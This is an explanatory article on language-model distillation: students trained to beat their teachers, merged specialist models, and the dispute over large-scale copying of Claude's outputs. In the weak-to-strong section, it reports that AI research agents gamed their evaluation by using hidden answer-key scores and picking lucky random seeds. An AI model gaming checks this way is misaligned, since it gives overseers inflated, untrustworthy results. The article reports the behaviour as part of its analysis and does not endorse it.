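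It may be impossible to give systems both the same budget and the same number of attempts, because one attempt by an expensive model may cost as much as ten by a cheap one. Researchers could run the comparison with equal attempts to test whether different models contribute different ideas, then with equal spending to test whether a customer should pay for them.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Running the best model once, with a larger allowance for reasoning and tool use, would show how much extra computation helps without combining outputs. Running that model several times and combining the outputs by a fixed method would show the benefit of having more than one draft. Applying the same method to outputs from different models would isolate the benefit of using different models. A trained orchestrator such as Fugu-Ultra would have to beat this fixed combination of different models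 to show that its planning adds anything.

None of the tests above includes all of these baselines. Among the tests with frontier models, OpenRouter's comes closest to isolating the effect of diversity, because it replaces one Opus run with GPT-5.5. ODSA comes closest to isolating the effect of the orchestrator's planning.

A customer who needs the highest possible accuracy may not care whether the budgets were equal. If Opus can't get past 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro at any budget, a system that reaches 73.7% is useful even at five times the price. To find out whether Opus has such a limit, researchers would have to measure how its accuracy changes as its budget grows. In Meng and Zhang's tests, the gain from a larger budget depended heavily on the method. At about 22 times the cost of a single answer, voting raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 62.0% to only 65.3%, while ODSA raised it to 75.3%.

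## Students tested against their teachers

In 2026, several research groups trained students that scored higher than their teachers, mostly in mathematics. The largest lead in mathematics was 13 percentage points, by a student that also learned from an answer checker. The other leads in mathematics were under three points. Much other research on distillation compares a student only with a similar model trained without a teacher. That comparison can show whether distillation helps, but not whether the student beat its teacher.

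### Results from 2018 to 2023

The "born-again networks" of 2018 were image classifiers trained to imitate teachers of exactly the same design, and they became more accurate than those teachers. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) reports a related effect in language models. A student learned from a teacher that had the same design and amount of training and differed only in its random seed, and the student did better than it would have without a teacher.

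*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters at first judged the students to be about as good as ChatGPT. But accuracy tests showed that the students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and had closed little of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the training data covered well. These students learned from ChatGPT's finished answers, not by on-policy distillation.

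The third result is weak-to-strong generalization, from OpenAI in 2023. GPT-4 learned from the labels of a model at the level of GPT-2 and reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Researchers usually measure this effect as the "performance gap recovered":

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher),

where the ceiling is the score the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. Any value above zero means that the student beat its teacher.

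In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to train one with 4 billion to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. They measured how far the student closed the gap between its teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97%.

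The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they used scores from the hidden answer key to guide their search, and some exploited this by picking random seeds that happened to score well. Their best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only 0.5 points, within the noise.

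In these experiments the student is more capable than its teacher from the start, so one would expect it to do better. This differs from distilling a frontier model into a small one, where the student is the less capable model.

### Four methods from 2026

Four papers from 2026 report students that beat their teachers in mathematics. All four adapt on-policy distillation:

- Dr. OPD, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. OPD*, gives more weight to the teacher's scores where following them seems to produce right answers.
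- SD-OPD, from *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, strengthens habits that the student acquired in its own earlier training, if the teacher's probabilities support them.
- ExOPD, from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, pushes the student past the teacher in the direction that the teacher's own training took.
- On-policy reverse distillation, or OPRD, from Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, trains the student on graded answers and uses the teacher to speed this up.

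The table gives average scores on competition-style mathematics problems. The papers used different sets of tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Student's parameters | Teacher | Student before training | After ordinary on-policy distillation | After the new method | Teacher's score | Verifier grades the student? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. OPD | 1.7 billion | 4 billion parameters | 22.6% | 25.3% | 35.0% | 34.1% | Yes |
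| Dr. OPD | 4 billion | Same model after reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 55.6% | 57.8% | 55.2% | Yes |
| SD-OPD | 8 billion | 30 billion parameters | 37.0% | 65.7% | 76.1% | 73.8% | No |
| ExOPD | 4 billion | Same model after reinforcement learning | 15.4% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 46.0% | No |
| OPRD | 8 billion | 4 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning | 26.0% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 38.7% | Yes |

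### Dr. OPD

Ordinary on-policy distillation treats every token alike. But a teacher may give a token a low probability because it begins a wrong calculation, or only because the teacher would have worded the sentence differently. Correcting wrong calculations helps the student far more than correcting differences in wording.

Dr. OPD tries to tell them apart. The student writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. From the results, Dr. OPD estimates r, the small change to the student's parameters that would raise its accuracy fastest. For each token t, it also works out g, the change that would bring the student closer to the teacher at that point. The token's credit, c, measures how far the two changes agree:

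c = g · r.

A positive credit means that imitating the teacher at that token should make the student more accurate. The token's weight in the distillation loss is then

w = 1 + λc/σ,

where σ is the typical size of a credit and λ is 0.4. A helpful token of typical size gets a weight of 1.4, and an equally harmful one gets 0.6. The student takes one training step with these weights and then writes new answers.

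The answer checker supplies information the teacher lacks, but Dr. OPD keeps every weight positive, so the student always moves towards the teacher, though faster at some tokens than at others. Wang and colleagues prove that the weighted loss, like the ordinary one, reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. A student can therefore outperform its teacher this way only if it can't copy the teacher fully or if training stops early, and Wang and colleagues trained for only 50 steps.

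The 1.7-billion-parameter student beat its larger teacher by an average of 0.9 points across five tests. It was ahead on three of them, including both years of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Solving one or two more problems on a single year's AIME would raise the average by about that much.

How Wang and colleagues picked the result matters more than its size. They tested the student every ten training steps and reported its best score, so they used the same tests to choose the checkpoint and to evaluate it. They also tried five values of λ, and the student beat its teacher with only one. With the other four, it scored between 27.8% and 33.1%. The student's 9.7-point gain over ordinary distillation is much more convincing than its lead over the teacher. On coding tests, the student scored 48.4% and the teacher 52.7%.

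This teacher also had a lot of room to improve. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker raised the same 4-billion-parameter model from 34.1% to 55.2%. The improved version was then used to teach the original. A student trained with Dr. OPD reached 57.8% and beat the teacher on all five tests, while one trained with ordinary distillation reached 55.6%, slightly above the teacher.

### SD-OPD

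*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* measured how much the teacher's and student's probabilities differed on about 8,000 of the student's answers. The average difference at style tokens, such as connecting phrases and formatting, was 3.5 times that at mathematical tokens. Much of the training in ordinary distillation therefore goes toward matching the teacher's writing style.

SD-OPD takes the strength of each update from the student's own history instead. It compares the current student with its base model, the version that had only learned to predict text and had no further training in answering questions. At each token, it calculates two numbers:

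- how much more likely the token is under the student than under its base model, log(p_student / p_base)
- how much more likely it is under the teacher than under the student, log(p_teacher / p_student).

SD-OPD subtracts from each of the two numbers its average over the possible next tokens. If the two results have the same sign, it updates the student with a strength equal to the first result. If the signs differ, it makes no update for that token.

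Ignoring the averages, suppose a token has a probability of 10% under the base model, 20% under the student and 40% under the teacher. Earlier training made the token more likely, and its probability is higher still under the teacher, so SD-OPD strengthens it by log 2, or about 0.69. If the teacher's probability were 15%, SD-OPD would make no change.

The student's probabilities change after every round, so its habits can build on one another. When the researchers fixed the first number at its starting value, a 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 34.5% instead of 52.6%. When they removed the teacher, the student's answers shrank to 13 tokens or fewer and it scored zero on every test.

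No verifier grades the student in SD-OPD. The student has earlier training that the teacher lacks, and the teacher selects which parts of it to strengthen. This makes SD-OPD the best of the four examples of a student using what it already knew.

The 8-billion-parameter student beat its teacher on four of six tests. Its average lead across the six tests was 2.3 points, the same gain it would get from solving about four more problems on a single 30-problem competition. In the other four pairings of student and teacher, the student finished 3 to 21 points behind, although SD-OPD beat ordinary distillation in all five pairings.

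The size difference is also less impressive than it looks, because the teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The student therefore does more computation per token than its teacher.

With its "thinking" mode off, the student may also have learned to do what it could already do with the mode on. Qwen3-8B reasons at length before answering in this mode, but the researchers trained and tested it with the mode off. When the same teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student, answers grew from about 1,700 tokens to 6,000 within 20 rounds. The main comparison doesn't include the 8-billion-parameter student's score with thinking on. Ordinary distillation lengthened answers almost as much, though, so a recovered ability can't explain the gain over it.

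### ExOPD

In the main ExOPD experiments, the teacher is the student's own model after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. The difference between the two models' probabilities therefore records what the teacher learned. ExOPD trains the student to go further in the same direction. Its target, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, is

log p_target = log p_teacher + (λ − 1)(log p_teacher − log p_start),

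where p_start is the probability under the student's starting version. When λ is 1, this is ordinary distillation. Yang and colleagues use 1.25.

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and reinforcement learning raised the first one's probability from 50% to 80%. Its odds rose from 1:1 to 4:1. ExOPD multiplies the new odds by the fourth root of four, about 1.41, which gives odds of about 5.7:1, or a probability of about 85%.

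A verifier graded the teacher's answers during its reinforcement learning, but nothing grades the student's answers during distillation. The student therefore gets no information about which answers are right beyond what the teacher had. Extrapolation improves accuracy only if the teacher's training was moving in a good direction and stopped too soon. It also exaggerates any bad behavior the teacher learned, and training became less stable at λ = 1.5.

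With ExOPD, the student scored 48.0% in mathematics and its teacher 46.0%. On code, the student scored 62.1% and its teacher 61.2%. To check whether the teacher had simply needed more training, Yang and colleagues gave it another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its mathematics score to 46.9%. ExOPD reached 48.0% in 50 steps. In another test, one student learned from both the mathematics and the coding teacher, and beat the first by 1.7 points in mathematics and the second by 0.8 points on code. ExOPD's students also wrote longer answers, so some of the gain may come from using more computation per problem.

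Later comparisons found smaller gains. Wang and colleagues ran ExOPD with a 4-billion-parameter teacher from the same research, and the student scored 55.3% on a different mix of tests, compared with 55.2% for the teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, ExOPD scored 44.4% with a teacher from another model family, while ordinary distillation scored 50.7%.

ExOPD didn't beat a much stronger teacher either. A 4-billion-parameter student reached 45.3% with a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7%. Ordinary distillation reached 42.6%.

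### Reverse distillation

Ordinary on-policy distillation can make a good student worse. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with JustRL-1.5B, a model improved through reinforcement learning. When its teacher was its own earlier, weaker version, the student lost its gains. It fell to the same level when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though that teacher had scored slightly higher than the student.

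The paper's explanation is that the two teachers, despite their different scores, gave almost the same probabilities on the text the student wrote. So a teacher's test score is a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports a similar decline on AIME with the same student and its earlier version, even though the student wrote only the first part of each answer during training.

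OPRD avoids this by never making the teacher's probabilities the target. The student writes answers, a verifier grades them, and the grades determine a change, g, to the student's scores for each possible token. This is ordinary reinforcement learning. OPRD then compares the teacher's probabilities before and after its own reinforcement learning to find d, the direction in which the teacher changed. The update becomes

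g + λ(d · g)d,

with λ set to 0.5. The part of g that lies along the teacher's direction grows by half, and the rest stays the same.

OPRD amplifies the grades' effect even when they push the student away from the teacher. If g has a component of −4 along the teacher's direction, OPRD makes it −6, so the student moves away faster. Park and colleagues phase in this part gradually, because early in training the student's graded answers are less reliable evidence that the teacher is wrong.

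Only the verifier provides information about which answers are right. If all of a student's answers to a problem receive the same grade, g is zero and the student learns nothing from the verifier or the teacher. This happened in an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which gave invalid answers to most of the logic puzzles.

The student's score of 51.9% in mathematics, like the other scores after training in that row of the table, is an average over five points during training. With reinforcement learning and no teacher, the student averaged 39.4%, already above the teacher's 38.7%. The larger student could therefore pass the smaller teacher with the verifier alone, and the teacher mainly made training faster. With OPRD, students reached their teachers' level in 33% to 67% fewer updates.

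Park and colleagues call the teacher weak because it is smaller, but it started with a higher score than the student, 38.7% to 26.0%, because it had already been trained with reinforcement learning. So the experiment doesn't show a student learning from a teacher that is worse at the task. In a separate test that comes closer, a teacher that solved only 29% of a set of logic puzzles helped a student reach about 88%.

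OPRD's student beat its teacher by 10.5 points on logic puzzles and by 2.0 points on code, where the student had 14 billion parameters and the teacher 8 billion. On tasks that involve images and tools, the student's average over the course of training was 0.2 points below the teacher's, though the student finished ahead. One student learned from four teachers, each trained on a different kind of puzzle, and beat each teacher on the kind that teacher was trained on.

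When the teacher was larger than the student, students trained with OPRD outperformed those trained with ordinary distillation, but not their teacher. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 33.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.3% for its 8-billion-parameter teacher.

### Weak and strong teachers in pretraining

The four methods above start from a student that has finished pretraining. Lu and Liu used distillation during pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. Their student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. They paired it with 24 teachers that had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens.

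The student's loss was a mixture:

(1 − α) × error in predicting the real next token + α × divergence from the teacher.

α sets how much the student learns from the teacher, from 0 (ordinary pretraining) to 1 (learning only from the teacher). Weak teachers worked best when α was low, so that the student still learned mainly from real text, which supplies information the teacher may lack.

Lu and Liu report gains relative to the same student without distillation, which averaged 40.1% over 15 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Applying the average gain to that score gives a rough estimate of how each student compares with its teacher:

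| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Gain over undistilled student | Distilled student (estimated) | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 30 billion | 1.3% | 40.6% | 37.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 1.5% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 4.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |
| 8 billion | 30 billion | 4.3% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | 2.8% | 41.2% | 46.6% |

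The first student outperformed its teacher, but it would have done so without distillation. The same is true of the second, whose teacher differs only in its random seed. By this estimate, no student in the 24 pairings outperformed a teacher that was better than the undistilled student. The study therefore shows that weak teachers can be useful, but gives no reason to expect a student to outperform a strong one.

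In the last two rows, training the largest teacher on ten times as much text raised its own accuracy by 3.9 points but cut the student's gain from 4.3% to 2.8%. Lu and Liu attribute this to a poor match between a large, heavily trained teacher and a small student. They used the test results to choose the best of six values of α for each pairing, which probably slightly overstates the smallest gains.

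### Apple's distillation scaling law

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study by Apple researchers, gives a formula for how well a student will predict text. The researchers fitted it to experiments with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. It predicts the student's loss, L_S, which is lower for a better model:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α′ + B/D_S^β′)^γ′.

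L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L̃_S is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining symbols are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their data.

The formula is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. A larger student or more training data shrinks the penalty towards zero. A better teacher has a lower loss but raises the penalty, because it is harder to imitate. Past a certain point, the penalty rises faster than the teacher's loss falls, and the student gets worse.

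Since the penalty is always positive, the formula never predicts that a student will beat its teacher. Some of Apple's students did, which the researchers describe as weak-to-strong generalization. The formula still predicts most results to within about 1%.

Distillation does better than ordinary pretraining when the student's training data or computing budget is limited, but ordinary pretraining catches up given enough of either. If the developer also has to train the teacher, and will use it for only one student, spending the whole budget on ordinary pretraining gives a better model.

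In Apple's experiments, a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu found the same when the test text resembled the students' training data. But on other kinds of text and on tests of knowledge and reasoning, some teachers with a higher loss produced better students.

### More data, less benefit

Distillation also loses its advantage when a developer has plenty of examples of good answers. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) taught models to follow instructions using up to 939,000 requests with written responses. They trained a 70-billion-parameter teacher on these examples, then trained smaller students either directly on the examples or by distillation from that teacher.

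With 10,000 examples, distillation raised the average score by up to 5 points more than direct training. With all 939,000 examples, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 51.5% by distillation and 51.6% by direct training, both about 15 points below the teacher's 66.4%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the teacher could add little because it had learned from the same examples as the student. When they then tried Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a stronger teacher with broader training, the student's average rose by about 4 points but remained well below the original teacher's.

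### Limits of the evidence

None of the teachers in these experiments was a frontier model. In the four methods from 2026, the largest student had 14 billion parameters and the largest teacher 30 billion, and almost all the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Reinforcement learning could still improve some of the teachers a great deal, as it did the one that Dr. OPD's small student beat. Frontier developers already train their models heavily on mathematics and code with verifiers, so a student probably has less to gain from such training.

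All four methods also need the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out black-box teachers. OPRD also needs a copy of the teacher from before its reinforcement learning.

Mathematics suits these methods because a program can check the answers and success depends more on problem-solving skill than on facts. Students in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* mostly failed to learn new facts. A small student could therefore beat its teacher at competition problems and still know far less about medicine or law. The main comparisons for the four methods cover mathematics, code, logic puzzles and visual tasks, and none measures broad factual knowledge.

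## Distillation in released models

Companies rarely publish the training data for the models they release, so outsiders often can't tell whether a distilled model outperforms its teacher or why. DeepSeek documented its 2025 distilled models unusually well, and all of them scored below their teacher. Some later models have probably outperformed models they learned from, but only after a lot of other training.

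Developers use distillation at two points in training. Near the start, a company can train its model on a stronger model's written answers. Near the end, it can merge several specialist versions of its own model into one student.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It then fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the smaller models had no reinforcement learning, so their scores show what distillation can do without it.

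| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2029 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1205 |
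| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |

No student beat R1 on any test. The best student trailed by 2.8 points on MATH-500 and by 6 to 8 points on the other three percentage scores. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 86.7% on AIME with a majority vote over 64 answers to each problem, which is higher than R1's score with single answers but equal to R1's score with majority voting.

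DeepSeek emphasised that even its smallest student did better at mathematics than "the best closed-source models". That student scored 28.9% on AIME, against 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Unlike R1, the student's teacher, those two models were not trained to reason at length. OpenAI's o1 was, and it scored 79.2%. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the student scored 33.8% and Claude 65.0%. A small model can therefore beat a well-known frontier model on one kind of test while remaining far behind the model it learned from.

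Distillation from R1 still helped a smaller model more than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. A model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the distilled models substantially, but left that experiment to others.

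### Merging specialists

Reinforcement learning in one field can weaken a model in another. Many developers therefore train several copies of one general model, each in a different field, such as mathematics or coding. A student model, usually another copy of the general model, then learns from all of these specialists by on-policy distillation.

A program sends each of the student's answers to the specialist in that answer's subject, which scores the answer token by token. The developer decides which specialist teaches which subject, as the theory of joining specialists requires.

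*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes merging more than ten specialists in this way. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists nine. Hugging Face points out that the specialists are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. A merged student that beats its specialists has therefore not outperformed a stronger model from another company.

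*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion parameters, compares the merged student with the specialist for each kind of task:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before merging | After merging | Specialist | Student's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | +4.0 |
| Multi-Challenge | Long conversations | 60.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | +0.5 |
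| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | −0.8 |
| TauBench Telecom | Customer service | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | −1.1 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | −1.3 |
| GDPVal | Office work | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | −2.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | −3.4 |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | −3.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | −5.4 |
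| BrowseComp | Web research | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | −6.6 |
| OmniScience | Avoiding invented facts | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | −8.3 |

The student beat the specialist on two of the 11 benchmarks, one of them by only half a point. On average, it gained 9.3 points from merging and finished 2.6 points behind the specialists. This is useful because one model comes close to all the specialists. NVIDIA credits the student's lead on Terminal Bench mostly to data-science tasks, where the student may have used skills from the office-work specialist.

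On Humanity's Last Exam, the student closed only 17% of the gap. According to NVIDIA, this is because the reasoning specialist had learned from answers the student had never seen, written by another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A specialist can only score what the student writes, so it can't easily teach a line of reasoning that the student rarely attempts.

NVIDIA tried to fix this by briefly fine-tuning the student on the specialists' training data before merging. That raised the final score from 35.3 to 46.7 on GDPVal and from 33.0 to 44.4 on BrowseComp, but only from 26.3 to 26.7 on Humanity's Last Exam.

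While training a later model, NVIDIA found that some scores peaked within a few steps of merging and then fell (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). It split the merging into two stages, of 30 and 40 steps, and put the fastest-improving subjects in the first.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives a more favourable result. The merged student scored higher than its best teacher on eight of 12 benchmarks, but on five of the 12, that teacher was an earlier version of the student. On the other seven, where the best teacher was a separately trained specialist, the student scored higher on five, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and lower on two, including BrowseComp by 6.3 points.

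By default, Xiaomi also adds rewards for successful outcomes during merging, so some of those small leads may come from a verifier. Other developers leave these rewards out, as *Motif 3* (2026) does when it merges seven specialists.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested merging on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a training loss that depends only on the specialists' probabilities. The student closed about 94% of the gap to its specialists. It beat the relevant specialist by 1.7 points on one of five tests, AIME 2026, but trailed it by 3.3 points on AIME 2025.

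*NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports that a merged student beat all four of its specialists on AIME 2025. Across all the benchmarks, though, it averaged 3.2 points less than the best specialist on each. The developers think the student recombined knowledge from several specialists, but the AIME result could also be luck, since the test has only 30 problems.

### A specialist that passed DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one test

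NVIDIA's reasoning specialist is a rare documented case of a model that learned from a stronger model's answers and then outscored it on a benchmark. To make the training data, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve problems in mathematics, science and programming. An AI judge compared the mathematics solutions with reference answers, and NVIDIA kept only those it marked correct, which left 545,431 examples. NVIDIA fine-tuned its model on the combined data and then applied reinforcement learning.

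| Benchmark | Before this training | Specialist | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMOAnswerBench | 84.5 | 92.5 | 88.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.7 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| Apex Shortlist (competition mathematics) | 68.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| GPQA | 85.0 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 32.1 | 34.5 |

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* treats differences of up to one point as noise. By that standard, the specialist beat its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on one benchmark, tied on four and lost on one. The comparison uses the teacher's "high" reasoning setting. The teacher might have scored higher at the "max" setting, which NVIDIA used to generate proofs for the training data.

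The 4.5-point lead on IMOAnswerBench doesn't show that imitation alone can beat a teacher. The reference answers added information about which solutions were right, and reinforcement learning provided further training. NVIDIA doesn't report scores from between the two stages, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The reinforcement learning focused on subjects such as sociology and the humanities, but NVIDIA reports that it improved every domain.

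The specialist was also an intermediate model. After merging, the released model tied DeepSeek-V4-Pro on IMOAnswerBench, at 88.6, but scored well below it on Humanity's Last Exam, at 26.7.

### The dispute over copying

NVIDIA named its teacher, but other companies may have reasons not to. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of secretly copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It says it traced the exchanges to these developers through internet addresses, account data and other technical evidence.

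Many of the requests concerned coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some of their requests, Moonshot and DeepSeek tried to get Claude to write out its reasoning, which is particularly valuable as training text.

Anthropic concludes that these companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its evidence supports the claim that the companies collected Claude's outputs on a large scale, but doesn't measure how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the argument to defend export controls on advanced chips.

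Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on training language models with human feedback, thinks copying contributes less than this suggests. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) responds to a claim that distillation had become more important. He says developers use copied answers mainly near the start of post-training, to give a model its first examples of good reasoning. A typical dataset has around a million prompts.

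He expects the largest benefit when a model enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American companies are far ahead. Seven open models that NVIDIA tested for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* scored between 1% and 16% on it, so even a modest set of good answers might help.

Lambert says a developer must then generate and filter much more data and run extensive reinforcement learning to approach the level of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. He thinks copying contributes less as developers spend more on these later stages. He says the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that the makers of fully open models have struggled to use the newest frontier models in their training recipes. He gives no figure for the gain, and he is an outsider inferring how Moonshot and Z.ai train their models.

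The number of exchanges doesn't settle the disagreement. Moonshot's 3.4 million would be more than enough for a dataset of the size Lambert describes, and MiniMax's 13 million would be enough for several. But an agent can need dozens of exchanges to finish one coding task, so the number of useful examples could be much smaller than the number of exchanges. Z.ai isn't among the companies that Anthropic accuses.

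The two accounts also differ on reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which would let Claude serve as a judge. Lambert replies that the samples were too few to matter much. DeepSeek's own figures partly support him. It trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1 described in *DeepSeek-R1*, with reinforcement learning on about 5.3 million answers, so 150,000 grades would have covered less than 3% of them. But a developer can train its own judge on a small number of grades and use it millions of times. DeepSeek trained the model that rewarded R1 for helpfulness on only 66,000 pairs of answers.

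### What Kimi K3's scores can show

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, five months after Anthropic's accusation. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, gives scores for K3 and its rivals from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm:

| Model | Weights | Intelligence Index v4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 58.9 |
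| Kimi K3 | Open | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 55.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51.1 |

These scores are from mid-2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

K3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released after it made the accusation. If Moonshot trained K3 on the Claude answers it had collected by February, K3 probably outperforms the versions of Claude that wrote them. Moonshot may also have copied newer models that nobody has identified, in which case K3 may not have outperformed all of its teachers.

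It still wouldn't show that copying made K3 strong. K3's strength could also come from its 2.78 trillion parameters, or from the nine specialists that Moonshot trained by reinforcement learning and then merged. To isolate the effect of copying, Moonshot would have to train K3 again without the copied answers and keep everything else the same. DeepSeek came closer to such a test when it compared two 32-billion-parameter models, but neither model had both copied answers and large-scale reinforcement learning, as a current model might.

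Some Chinese models produce responses that identify them as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. This is evidence that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much the text improved the models. A company could also collect some of Claude's text by accident, since public web pages contain it.

Weaknesses are even harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 is far behind frontier models in cybersecurity and mathematics, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. But a company that spent most of its effort on coding and office tasks could produce the same pattern without distilling another model. A weakness in mathematics is particularly poor evidence, because mathematics was one of the subjects that models distilled from R1 learned best.

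K3's gap to Fable 5 doesn't show that a student must stay behind its teacher either. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have taught K3 or GLM-5.2, in which case the 2.8-point gap is between two competitors. Even if Fable 5 had been the teacher, reinforcement learning with a verifier would have rewarded K3 for correct answers whether or not Fable 5 could produce them. Students trained this way have overtaken their teachers in controlled experiments, and NVIDIA's specialist did so on olympiad mathematics. How far such a student gets beyond its teacher depends on its own abilities, the verifier and the amount of further training.
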